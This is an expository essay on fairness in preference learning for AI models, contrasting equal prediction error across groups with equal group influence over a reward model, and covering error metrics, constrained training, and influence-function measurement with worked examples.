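# Equal error across groups versus equal influence over the model

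## What do the two standards ask of a model trained on people's preferences?

Developers of AI systems often train one model on the choices of many people, who disagree. When the disagreement follows group lines, such as nationality, age, religion or taste, the model can be fair to the groups in two senses. *Outcome parity* means that the model's error in predicting preferences is the same for every group, and *procedural parity* means that every group has equal influence over what the model learns. Meeting one standard sometimes brings about the other, but a simple numerical example with three groups is enough to show that it doesn't always.

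### From people's choices to a trained model

The model is trained on pairwise preference data, which people produce by reading a prompt and two responses and marking the better response. Lambert (2025), in the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this format is used because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Labellers sometimes also mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred, so training does not distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

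From these comparisons developers train a reward model, a model that scores how much people would prefer a given response. The usual version relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. If the responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss.

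A language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Too much adjustment would ruin a capable model, so developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from its starting point. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β leaves the optimiser freer to raise the score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is now one of several stages in training a language model, and Lambert notes that many teams replace some or all of the human labels with judgments from other AI models.

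Nothing in this recipe mentions groups. To bring them in, one splits the training loss by group and gives each part a weight:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K

Here L₁ is the average loss on the first group's comparisons, w₁ is the weight on that loss, and the weights add up to one. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses a sum of this form as part of its training objective. Its method trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

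Pooling the data also weights people by how much they label, although nobody chose those weights. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in preference learning, points out that if group A supplies n_A comparisons and group B supplies n_B, pooling gives A the weight n_A / (n_A + n_B).

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that any model whose decisions affect several people raises a problem of social choice, the branch of economics that studies how to combine conflicting preferences. It argues that standard RLHF largely sidesteps this problem. The paper measures social welfare as a weighted sum of individual welfare, and defends this form with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem shows that, under some axioms of rational choice, social preference must be such a sum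 if society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It does not determine what the weights should be.

### What each standard requires

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) states a version of outcome parity for reward models, in which the probability that the model ranks the preferred response higher should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. Because exact equality is often unattainable, a model passes if no two groups differ in performance by more than a tolerance τ. Performance can be measured in several ways, including the average loss on a group's comparisons and the share of them that the model gets wrong, and these two measures can disagree.

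Procedural parity requires a definition of influence, roughly how much the trained model would change if a group's preferences changed. The closest idea in recent work comes from a simpler setting, in which several agents share one policy that repeatedly picks among options. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) distinguishes between the utility an agent gets from the policy and the agent's share in the decision, since an agent could do well under a policy it had no share in choosing. The paper treats representation as valuable regardless of the reward it produces.

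Both standards make sense only alongside the ordinary aim of learning what people prefer, because a useless model can meet both perfectly. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every comparison, so its average loss is the same for all groups. No group's preferences affect its scores, so all groups also have equal influence.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) defines procedural fairness as keeping distinct preference signals separate during reward modelling, but assesses it by accuracy per group, which measures outcomes. Its simulation has 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20, who favour concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model reached accuracies of 41.2%, 56.2% and 40.3% on the three groups. The paper calls the best-served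 group the majority, although all three were the same size. With 971 comparisons and a very simple model, the simulation is weak evidence about real systems, but it does show that accuracy can differ between groups of equal size.

If a model already predicts everyone's preferences equally well, the case for also giving people equal influence depends largely on the role of those who label the data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, for instance about what a community finds offensive. Or they may hold authority as a representative sample of the public, acting like a small legislature whose decisions give designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree. If annotators supply evidence about what groups prefer, prediction error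 is the natural test, as it is for a poll. If they hold authority, correctly predicting how a group would have voted is no substitute for letting it vote. If they only extend the designers' judgment, it is hard to see why either standard should apply.

### Three groups and one setting

Suppose a model has a single setting, x, between 0 and 1, such as how bluntly it answers. Three groups of equal size use the model. Two want x to be 0 and the third wants it to be 1. A group's loss is the squared distance between x and the value the group wants.

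With weights that add up to one, the training objective is w₁x² + w₂x² + w₃(1 − x)². Setting its derivative to zero gives x = w₃. More generally, the best setting is the weighted average of the groups' targets. A group's influence in this example therefore equals its weight, because if the group moves its target by some amount, the setting moves by that amount times the weight.

Procedural parity requires giving each group a weight of one third. The setting is then 1/3, and the groups' errors are 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9. Although every group has equal influence, the group that wants 1 has four times the error of each of the others.

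Outcome parity requires x² = (1 − x)², so x = 1/2 and every group's error is 1/4. To produce this result by weighting, the group that wants 1 must have half of the total weight. If the two groups that want 0 split the other half evenly, the group that wants 1 has twice the influence of either.

The average error rises from 0.222 to 0.25. The worst group's error falls from 0.444 to 0.25, but the error for the groups that want 0 more than doubles, from 0.111 to 0.25. No choice of x meets both standards.

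Outcome parity can also be impossible. If the second group had wanted 1/2 instead of 0, no setting would be equally far from all three groups.

Squared distance keeps the arithmetic simple, but a reward model behaves in much the same way. If two groups always choose response A and the third always chooses response B, x can stand for the predicted probability that a person prefers B. The Bradley-Terry loss is also lowest when x is the weighted average of the groups' choices, so equal weights again give x = 1/3, and equal error again requires x = 1/2.

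A modest difference in the groups' weights in the reward model can make a very large difference in what users see. A prediction of 1/3 means that B scores 0.69 points below A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates a known formula for the best policy under the drift penalty, which multiplies the starting model's odds by e raised to the score difference divided by β. If the starting model gave A and B even odds and β is 0.1, the odds of B become 1 to 1,024. A group with a third of the influence over the reward model would then see its preferred response about once in a thousand tries. At the equal-error setting, the scores tie and the odds stay even.

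When there is only one pair of responses, a difference in scores can match any split of votes. Real data has several responses, so the scores have to fit all the pairs at once. Shirali and colleagues prove that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of groups that each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. However much data the developers collect, the model will therefore fit some people's preferences imperfectly.

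### One vote per what?

If the two groups that want 0 merge into one, with the same members holding the same views, one vote per group gives each side half the weight, and the setting moves to 1/2. With one vote per person, the merged group has two thirds of the weight, and the setting stays at 1/3. Pooled training gives one vote per comparison by default, so its result differs from both whenever some people label more than others.

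| Unit with an equal vote | Weight of those who want 1 | Setting | Error for those who want 0 | Error for those who want 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Each group, before the merger | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Each group, after the merger | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each comparison, if those who want 1 supply a fifth of them | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The meaning of "equal influence" therefore depends on whether the unit is the person or the group. The United States Congress uses both, since House seats follow population while every state gets two senators. Shirali and colleagues favor counting persons equally, so they take the average reward across the population as the natural target and argue that any other weighting needs strong justification. But Coyne thinks that where a majority and a minority of annotators differ sharply, both the evidence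 role and the authority role may call for weighting by group membership.

Outcome parity also depends on how people are grouped, although the merger above doesn't show this because the merged groups agreed. Suppose three equal-sized groups want 0, 1/2 and 1, and we merge the first two. A setting of 7/12 then gives the merged group and the remaining group the same average error, about 0.174. This parity hides a wide gap within the merged group, where the error is 0.340 for those who want 0 and 0.007 for those who want 1/2.

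Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced the choice between people and groups in *Demographic Pluralism*. Their method estimates how a country would answer a survey question. A language model generates viewpoints for many demographic groups, and the method combines them, weighting the groups by population, equally, or so that smaller groups count for more. Equal weighting came closest to the real survey answers overall, which is surprising at first because population weights seem the obvious choice for estimating the opinion of the whole population. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their method's larger error for the groups with more weight. The gain over population weighting was small, under 3% on the main benchmark for each of the four language models they tried. The result is evidence about where the method errs and is no reason to think that groups, rather than people, deserve equal votes.

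### Why the choice matters

Reward models in use reflect some groups' preferences better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models on survey questions and found that they consistently favoured the opinions of some sociodemographic groups. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared how well reward models predict the choices of users with common preferences and users with rare ones. On the Personal-LLM benchmark, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 87.88% of the majority's choices and 56.67% of the minority's. On another benchmark, DSP, the figures were 78.76% and 31.47%, the latter below the 50% expected from random guessing.

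These gaps violate outcome parity whatever their cause, but whether they violate procedural parity depends on the cause. If the minority's comparisons carried as much weight per person as everyone else's and its members were simply outnumbered, the model met the standard of one vote per person. It failed that standard if they supplied fewer comparisons and pooling reduced their weight. Zhao and colleagues suspect both causes, with rare preferences having fewer or noisier examples and common ones dominating the training signal. More data from an under-sampled group would restore its influence per person, but the model might still predict the group's preferences badly if most other people want the opposite.

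Separate models for separate groups would avoid some of this. But developers often do not know which group a user belongs to, and Shirali and colleagues add that on questions of truth or safety, a shared answer may matter more than catering to each person's taste. Some decisions also need a single rule. In the allocation of donor kidneys, a case Wojtowicz and colleagues study, that rule has to cover every patient on the list, including those who would have chosen a different one.

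## How is equal error measured in a preference model?

Developers measure a reward model's error for a group by testing the model on comparisons by the group's members that were not used in training. They can use any of several formulas to reduce the results to a single number, and two groups can have equal error under one formula but very different error under another.

### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

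Let p be the probability that the model gives to the response a person chose. Group accuracy is the share of a group's comparisons in which p is above one half. Group log loss is the training loss from the previous section, averaged over the group's n comparisons:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p

A model is calibrated for a group if its probabilities match the group's choices, so that members choose 70% of the responses that the model gives a 70% chance of being chosen. To measure miscalibration, one sorts the predictions into bins by probability and averages the gaps between each bin's predicted and actual shares, weighting each bin by its size.

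Suppose three groups ask about different subjects, and in each pair of responses, one is more popular within the group. The last column of the table gives the log loss in excess of the best possible predictor's.

| Group | Members who choose the popular response | Probability the model gives it | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration gap | Log loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 | 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
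| B | 80% | 0.6 | 80% | 0.592 | 0.2 | 0.092 |
| C | 60% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |

The model is equally accurate for groups A and B, but its log loss is higher for B because it is underconfident about B's choices. It is equally calibrated for A and C, but its accuracy differs by 20 points between them.

Accuracy is enough if the reward model only has to pick the better of two responses. If an optimiser trains a language model on the scores, how far apart the two scores are also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure that. Calibration is a weak test by itself, since even the useless model from the previous section, which predicts 50% for every comparison, is calibrated for every group.

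### The noise floor

A model given only the prompt and the responses can predict at most 60% of group C's choices, because the group's members split 60 to 40. The remaining 40% error is the group's noise floor. Subtracting the noise floor from a group's total error leaves the error that a better model could remove, which is zero for both A and C. The floor depends on the model's inputs. A personalised model, which is also given a user's earlier choices, might distinguish C's two camps and predict more than 60% of their choices.

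People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. It lists 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt twice, 15 to 90 points apart. The search only looked for differences of at least 15 points, so it can't be used to estimate how common inconsistent scoring is. Such inconsistency makes a model's accuracy hard to interpret. The base reward model in *PEBS* (2026) predicts 64% of the choices of PRISM users who were not in its training data, about three percentage points more than a model with a fourteenth of the parameters. Some of the other 36% is probably noise that no model could predict, but we can't tell how much from accuracy alone.

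Estimating an error floor requires several labels for the same item. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used five severity ratings for each of 9,553 bullying comments on Instagram. Its models predict how the ratings split, and their error is measured by the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between predicted and actual shares. In simulations, even a perfect forecast of how people in general would split scored 0.069, because five ratings are a small sample. The starting model scored 0.294, so at most 0.225 of its error was avoidable.

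They then compared men and women on a second dataset, of irony labels. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.283 against men's labels and 0.318 against women's. Training on the full split of labels improved the scores to 0.205 and 0.244 but did not narrow the gap. Bisharat and colleagues warn that part of the gap may be a difference in floors, since a group's floor is higher when its labels are fewer or more divided. For example, if half of a group finds a comment ironic, the share who do in a random sample of members has a variance of 0.05 for a sample of five and 0.125 for a sample of two. A perfect forecast would then have two and a half times the squared error for a group that supplied two labels per comment instead of five.

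### Inequality indices

With dozens of groups or thousands of users, a list of errors is hard to read. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, borrow summary measures from the study of income inequality. Write E for the error of one user or group, Ē for the average error and n for the number of users or groups. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two of them, divided by the average error:

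G = Σ |E_u − E_v| / (2n²Ē), summed over all ordered pairs u, v

The Atkinson index has a parameter ε that sets which end of the distribution counts most:

A = 1 − (1/Ē) · (average of E^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 1, the geometric mean of the errors replaces the expression after the dot. Both indices are zero when all errors are equal. In the earlier example with one setting, the errors of 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9 have a Gini coefficient of 0.33 and an Atkinson index of 0.21 at ε = 1.

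Inequality indices designed for incomes can mislead when applied to errors, because lower errors are better. As ε grows, the Atkinson index approaches 1 minus the ratio of the smallest value to the average. The smallest income belongs to the poorest person, but the smallest error belongs to the best-served user, so a high ε makes the index most sensitive to the wrong user. Computing the index on accuracies would fix this.

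The Gini coefficient also changes when it is calculated from accuracies instead of errors. Two groups with errors of 5% and 10% have a Gini of 0.167, but the Gini of their accuracies, 95% and 90%, is 0.014. And if the errors rise to 40% and 45%, their Gini falls to 0.029, although both groups are worse off and the gap between them is the same size.

Gowaikar and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,000 people who had each rated 100 jokes. Compared with simple normalisation, a more elaborate way of rescaling the ratings lowered the Gini from 0.143 to 0.102. But the mean squared error rose from 0.266 to 0.886, and the largest gap between two users rose from 0.76 to 2.19. Some of the increase may reflect a change of units, since each method rescales the ratings that the model has to predict. The Gini doesn't depend on units, so it also doesn't change when everyone's error grows by the same proportion.

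Indices over individual users also pick up chance differences. If a model correctly predicts each user's choices 70% of the time and the test has 20 comparisons per user, chance alone produces a Gini coefficient of about 0.08 in the measured accuracies.

### Fairness Aware Reward Optimization

Choi and colleagues build a fairness measure into training itself. Their method, FARO, looks for the reward model r with the lowest loss among those that pass the tolerance test from the previous section, which they call τ-fairness:

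|q_i(r) − q_j(r)| ≤ τ for all groups i and j

They offer three versions of the performance measure q, all based on p, the probability given to the preferred response:

- Demographic parity compares the average of p between groups.
- Equalized odds compares the average of p separately for comparisons that the model ranks correctly and for those it ranks wrongly.
- Counterfactual fairness compares the average of p among people who share a second attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in an educational chatbot.

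Demographic parity usually requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. A lender satisfies it by approving equal shares of men and women, whether or not they would repay. In FARO, however, the labels already mark which response the person preferred, so a "positive" prediction is a correct one. The constraint therefore equalises a kind of accuracy with partial credit.

Demographic parity is only a loose version of outcome parity. Suppose the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.7 in all of one group's comparisons. For a second group, it gives the preferred response 0.9 in three quarters of comparisons and 0.1 in the rest. Both averages are 0.7, so demographic parity holds exactly, but the model's accuracy is 100% for the first group and 75% for the second.

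The constraint also doesn't adjust for noise floors. The predictions for A and C in the table above are the best possible by log loss, yet the average of p is 0.68 for A and 0.52 for C. Even if the model gave C's popular response a probability of 1, C's average would rise only to 0.60, so the model can't reach exact parity without making worse predictions for A.

Choi and colleagues' version of equalized odds departs further from equal error because it conditions on whether the model's own ranking was right. The usual definition compares people with the same true outcome. A model that averages 0.8 when right and 0.3 when wrong for every group satisfies their version, even if it is right 90% of the time for one group and 50% for another.

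Training attaches a penalty λ to each constraint and solves

min over r, max over λ ≥ 0: L(r) + λ · (violations)

The penalties start at zero. In each round, an inner loop trains the reward model with the penalties fixed, and an outer step then raises the penalty on every constraint that the model still violates, up to a cap R. After T rounds, the method averages the parameters of all the models. To save computation, it compares each group only with a reference group, so two other groups can differ by as much as the sum of their tolerances.

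Choi and colleagues prove a certificate for the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gaps exceed their tolerances by at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(ln(1/δ) / n_min))

The term ρ comes from stopping the inner loop early, and the second term shrinks with more rounds, so more computation reduces both. The third term depends on n_min, the number of comparisons in the smallest group. Only more data from that group reduces it, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The proof also assumes that the training loss is convex, which is not true of neural networks, so the guarantee does not strictly cover reward models built from language models.

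On US census data about employment, the demographic parity version cut the gap in average p from 0.037 to 0.007, while accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9%. For language models, Choi and colleagues trained on PRISM and tested on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. On questions with too little information to answer, the bias score under demographic parity fell from 14.73 to 6.81 for Gemma-2-2b, from 11.91 to 9.15 for Phi-3-Mini, and from 11.44 to 9.11 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell slightly, from 63.91% to 63.20%. The baseline was the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data.

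The groups in these results also differ from the groups in outcome parity, which are the people whose preferences the model predicts. FARO's groups can be users or people described in a prompt, and in either case they may not be the people who supplied the preferences. BBQ's groups are people described in a question. A model that stops guessing that the Muslim suspect planted the bomb treats Muslims better as subjects of conversation, but it may not predict Muslim users' preferences any better.

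### Gaps measured in reward models

The best-controlled evidence concerns dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a set of rules to translate 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the translations, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Each comparison appears in both versions with the same label, so differences in what people ask cannot explain the drop, though awkward translations might explain some of it. Because the labels came with the original texts, the study measures how well the models handle the dialect, not how well they predict its speakers' preferences.

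Zhao and colleagues found far larger gaps, of 31 and 47 points, but they had built their test populations to be imbalanced. In one, two common preference types together make up 85% of users, and three rare types make up 5% each. These results show how badly a model can serve a minority, but they don't measure how large the gaps are in practice.

Studies of real users give less clear results. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model on 25 overlapping samples of each of two datasets to test every comparison both with and without it in the training data. In one dataset, the model performed much worse on unseen comparisons for users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. But almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the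 gap may be due more to how the researchers recruited them than to their schooling.

*P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personalised reward model's accuracy on PRISM is 65.32% averaged over comparisons and 65.21% averaged over groups of similar users. The second average counts small groups as much as large ones, so the close match shows only that small groups fare about as well as large ones on average. The two averages could still agree if some groups of every size were at 50% and others at 80%.

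Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, measured average scores rather than error. They gave eight reward models 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields and found that every model's average score differed significantly between fields. They consider this unfair to people who work in the low-scoring fields. But a reward model's predictions depend only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so unequal average scores don't imply unequal error.

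*Reward Model Perspectives* turns a model's scores for the possible answers to an opinion survey question into a distribution and measures its distance from each group's actual answers. The groups ranked in a similar order across the seven models it covers, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and the models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Being close to a group's opinions on politics is different from predicting which chatbot responses its members will like, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the result of Verhoeven and colleagues, although it seems to.

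Song and colleagues also observed that the two models ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest gaps relative to their average scores, and suggested that better reward models are fairer. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) finds a more mixed pattern across 24 models. Higher-ranked models avoid stereotypes about race and religion more often, but not those about gender and profession.

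### Exact equality, minimax fairness and levelling down

Instead of equal errors, one can aim for the lowest possible error in the worst-served group:

minimise over models: max over groups of E

This is minimax fairness, and it differs from exact equality when one group is harder to predict. In the table above, C's accuracy cannot exceed 60%. To equalise accuracy, the model would have to lower A's to 60% by picking the less popular response in a third of A's comparisons, which would not help anyone in C. Minimax fairness does not require this, since the worst error is 40% either way, but forbidding it requires a tie-breaking rule.

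The main objection to exact equality is that it can be reached by levelling down, which here means making A worse off for nobody's benefit. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness methods reach equality this way, harming the better-served groups or even all groups. It attributes the problem to measures that capture only how performance is distributed, and finds that the field does not do the analysis needed to justify levelling down. FARO's constraints are open to the same objection because they penalise a gap without regard to how it is closed.

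One partial reply is to measure error above the noise floor. A and C then already have equal error, so parity requires no change. This helps less when a group is hard to predict because the model has little data on it, a gap that more data could close. A defender of equality can add that equality is one value among several. On this view, levelling down improves a situation in one respect but makes it worse overall, so a gap in error is always a reason to act but never enough to justify degrading the model.

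Equalising errors sometimes redistributes error between groups instead of levelling down. In the example with one setting, moving it from 1/3 to 1/2 helps one group at the others' expense, and whether that is fair is a separate question. The minimax setting in that example is also 1/2.

Zhao and colleagues aim for changes that help at least one group and hurt none, which avoids both levelling down and redistribution. Their method, PAFO, trains a specialised model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's score differences on that group's comparisons. On the DSP benchmark, giving minority comparisons more weight raised a personalised model's minority accuracy from 69.67% to 72.73% but lowered its majority accuracy from 78.40% to 76.38%. PAFO did better than the original model on both, with 74.47% for the minority and 78.72% for the majority. PAFO can do this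 partly because it takes each user's identity and past choices as input, so it can predict different choices for different people.

A model with one answer for everyone has less room to help one group without hurting another. In the example with one setting, x, every value from 0 to 1 is efficient, meaning that any change hurts someone. A rule against hurting anyone would therefore keep whatever value the developers started with, including x = 0, which ignores the third group completely.

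## How is a group's influence over a model measured?

Developers can estimate a group's influence in several ways, from counting its comparisons to retraining the model without them. These measures give different results even in the earlier example with one setting, where three groups have equal weight, two want the setting at 0, one wants it at 1, and training sets it to 1/3.

| Measure | Each group that wants 0 | The group that wants 1 |
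|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight in the objective | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Size of the weighted gradient | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Change in the setting after removing the group | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Influence function's estimate of that change | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Shapley value, scored by average error | +0.051 | −0.074 |
| Change in the setting per unit change in the group's target | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only the last row measures influence as defined earlier, which is how much the model changes when the group's preferences change. This resembles decisiveness in voting theory, the probability that changing a vote would change the outcome. Data share and weight match influence here because every group's loss has the same curvature, which is rarely true of real data.

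### Data share and weight

The simplest measure is a group's share of the comparisons. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool of annotators, whose membership roughly tracks the population, from a diverse pool, which has a wide range of relevant differences. Diversity may matter separately because some people think a minority should have some influence even when it is too small to earn a place by numbers. But both terms describe who is in the pool, and a group can be in the pool without affecting the model.

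*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) found that a group's share of the training data predicted its influence in one dataset but not in another. In the first, automatic rules labelled texts about chemicals and diseases, and rules that labelled more texts had more influence on the model's test loss. In the second, crowdworkers wrote 392,702 sentence pairs, with the most prolific writing 35,000, but the number a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

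A developer can offset a small share by raising the group's weight, but equal weights need not mean equal influence either. Suppose people rate how much better one response is than another. The model predicts the rating as θd, where d is the difference between the responses in some feature, such as length, and θ is a slope that the model learns. If group g's ratings follow its own slope θ_g, the training objective is

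Σ w_g m_g (θ − θ_g)²

where m_g is the average of d² over the pairs that the group rated. The best slope is

θ = Σ w_g m_g θ_g / Σ w_g m_g

A group's influence on the slope is therefore proportional to its weight times its mean squared feature. If two groups supply equal numbers of labels and their mean squared features are 4 and 1, the first group has 80% of the influence. If the first group's labels fit a slope of 1 and the second group's fit a slope of 0, the model learns 0.8. To have equal influence, the second group would need four times the weight of the first.

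The first group gets this advantage if the pairs it receives differ twice as much in length, even if it doesn't label more or care more. This is because a rating of two nearly identical responses provides little information about the slope.

### Who compares which responses

Reward models learn from choices, not numerical ratings, so how predictable a choice is also matters. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, show that in a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, a comparison contributes information in proportion to d²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person prefers the first response. If the groups' preferences are close to each other, a group's influence is roughly proportional to its weight times its average of this quantity. With one feature and a slope of 1, the values are:

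| Difference d | Probability of the likelier choice | Information, d²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

When two groups have equal weight and the first group's pairs differ by 1, the second group has about 68% of the influence if its pairs differ by 2. If its pairs differ by 6, it has only about 31%, because nearly everyone would choose the same response and the labels provide little information.

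The choice of which responses each group compares therefore affects how much influence that group has. If a language model writes two almost identical answers to one group's prompts and two clearly different answers to another's, the second group will shape the reward model more, even if both groups provide the same number of labels. Shen and colleagues recommend choosing pairs that differ in many ways but have moderate differences in reward. Their rule makes labelling more efficient, but it ignores who labels each pair, so it could unintentionally shift influence between groups. Giving every group the same pairs, or drawing each group's pairs at random from one pool, removes this source of inequality.

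A group's influence also depends on how attentively its members label. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention by multiplying the difference in reward by a factor below one, and shows that the maximum information in a label falls with the square of that factor. In this model, a group that labels with half the attention, perhaps because it has less time per comparison, provides at most a quarter of the information per label.

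Real models have many features, and a group can have a lot of influence over one and none over another. People who compare only medical answers may largely determine how the model scores those answers without affecting how it scores jokes. A single number for a group's influence therefore depends on which predictions the developer cares about.

### Why the size of the gradient fails

During training, each group's weighted gradient is its pull on the model, so the size of that pull might seem a natural measure of influence. But training settles where the pulls cancel. With two groups, this means

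w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂ = 0

so the pulls are equal in size whatever the weights. Suppose one group wants 0 and has a weight of 0.9, and the other wants 1 and has a weight of 0.1. The setting is 0.1, and each pull is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, although the first group has nine times the influence.

With three or more groups, the pulls can differ but still don't measure influence. In the first table, the group that wants 1 pulls twice as hard as either of the others because the setting is further from its target. A group that got exactly what it wanted would have a gradient of zero.

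### Removing the group and retraining

Deleting a group's data and retraining shows directly what the data did to the model, but the result depends on both the group's influence and how far its preferences are from everyone else's. Suppose three groups want a model's setting to be 0, 1/2 and 1, and training chooses the average, 1/2. Removing the middle group leaves the setting at 1/2, even though moving that group's target by 0.3 would move the setting by 0.1, as it would for either of the other groups. Changing the group's labels instead avoids this problem, but the developer then has to decide what preferences the new labels should express.

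Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and its results vary from run to run. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, repeating the training from different random starting points. On average, only 78% of the networks trained with the same importance weights agreed on a given test image. To separate a group's effect from chance, a developer needs several runs with the group's data and several without it.

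### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removal without retraining. Let F(θ) be the weighted training loss and θ̂ the trained parameters, where the gradient of F is zero. If the developer adds a small extra weight ε to group g, the new optimum θ(ε) satisfies

∇F(θ(ε)) + ε∇L_g(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L_g(θ̂) = 0

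dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L_g(θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the group means setting ε to −w_g, so the estimated change in the parameters is w_g H⁻¹∇L_g(θ̂). For the effect on a particular quantity f, such as one prediction or the loss on a test set, one multiplies by the gradient of f:

effect on f ≈ w_g ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_g

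The inverse Hessian is needed because the same gradient moves the model further where the loss has low curvature than where it has high curvature. To estimate the effect of changing a group's preferences instead of removing the group, one replaces ∇L_g with the change in that gradient when the group's labels change, and reverses the sign. This gives w_g in the example with one setting and w_g m_g divided by the total in the regression, as before.

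The removal estimate assumes that the curvature stays the same without the group. In the example with one setting, H is 2 and the gradient for the group whose best value is 1 is −4/3, so the estimated change is 1/3 × 1/2 × (−4/3) = −2/9. The true change is −1/3, because removing a third of the weight also removes a third of the curvature. Using the curvature of the remaining data, 4/3, makes the estimate exact in this example. This correction, called a Newton step, takes more computation because it needs a new inverse for every group.

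In 2019, Koh and colleagues tested how well influence functions predict the effects of removing whole groups from the training data. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and compared the predicted effects with the results of retraining. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, so influence functions were good at identifying which groups mattered most, but they usually underestimated the size of the effects, often by a lot. Koh and colleagues also built artificial cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign. All their models were logistic regressions, which are far simpler than a modern reward model.

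*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reduces the underestimation by dividing each example's estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in its own direction. The correction matters most when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. In tests that removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data, the corrected estimates were much more accurate than those from the standard formula.

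Correcting people one by one may help less with a large group of like-minded people. If the group that wants 1 has a thousand members, each has a leverage of only 1/3,000, so these individual corrections leave the group's total at about −2/9 instead of −1/3.

### Influence functions in reward models

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward models built on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Inverting the full Hessian is infeasible at this size, so they approximated it and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. They then estimated how each training comparison affected the loss on a small validation set of trusted comparisons.

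A test of influence functions used 15,000 comparisons of how helpful responses were, with some labels flipped to favour longer responses (6.56% of labels) or flattering ones (4.17%). Detection was measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Influence functions had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. On the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

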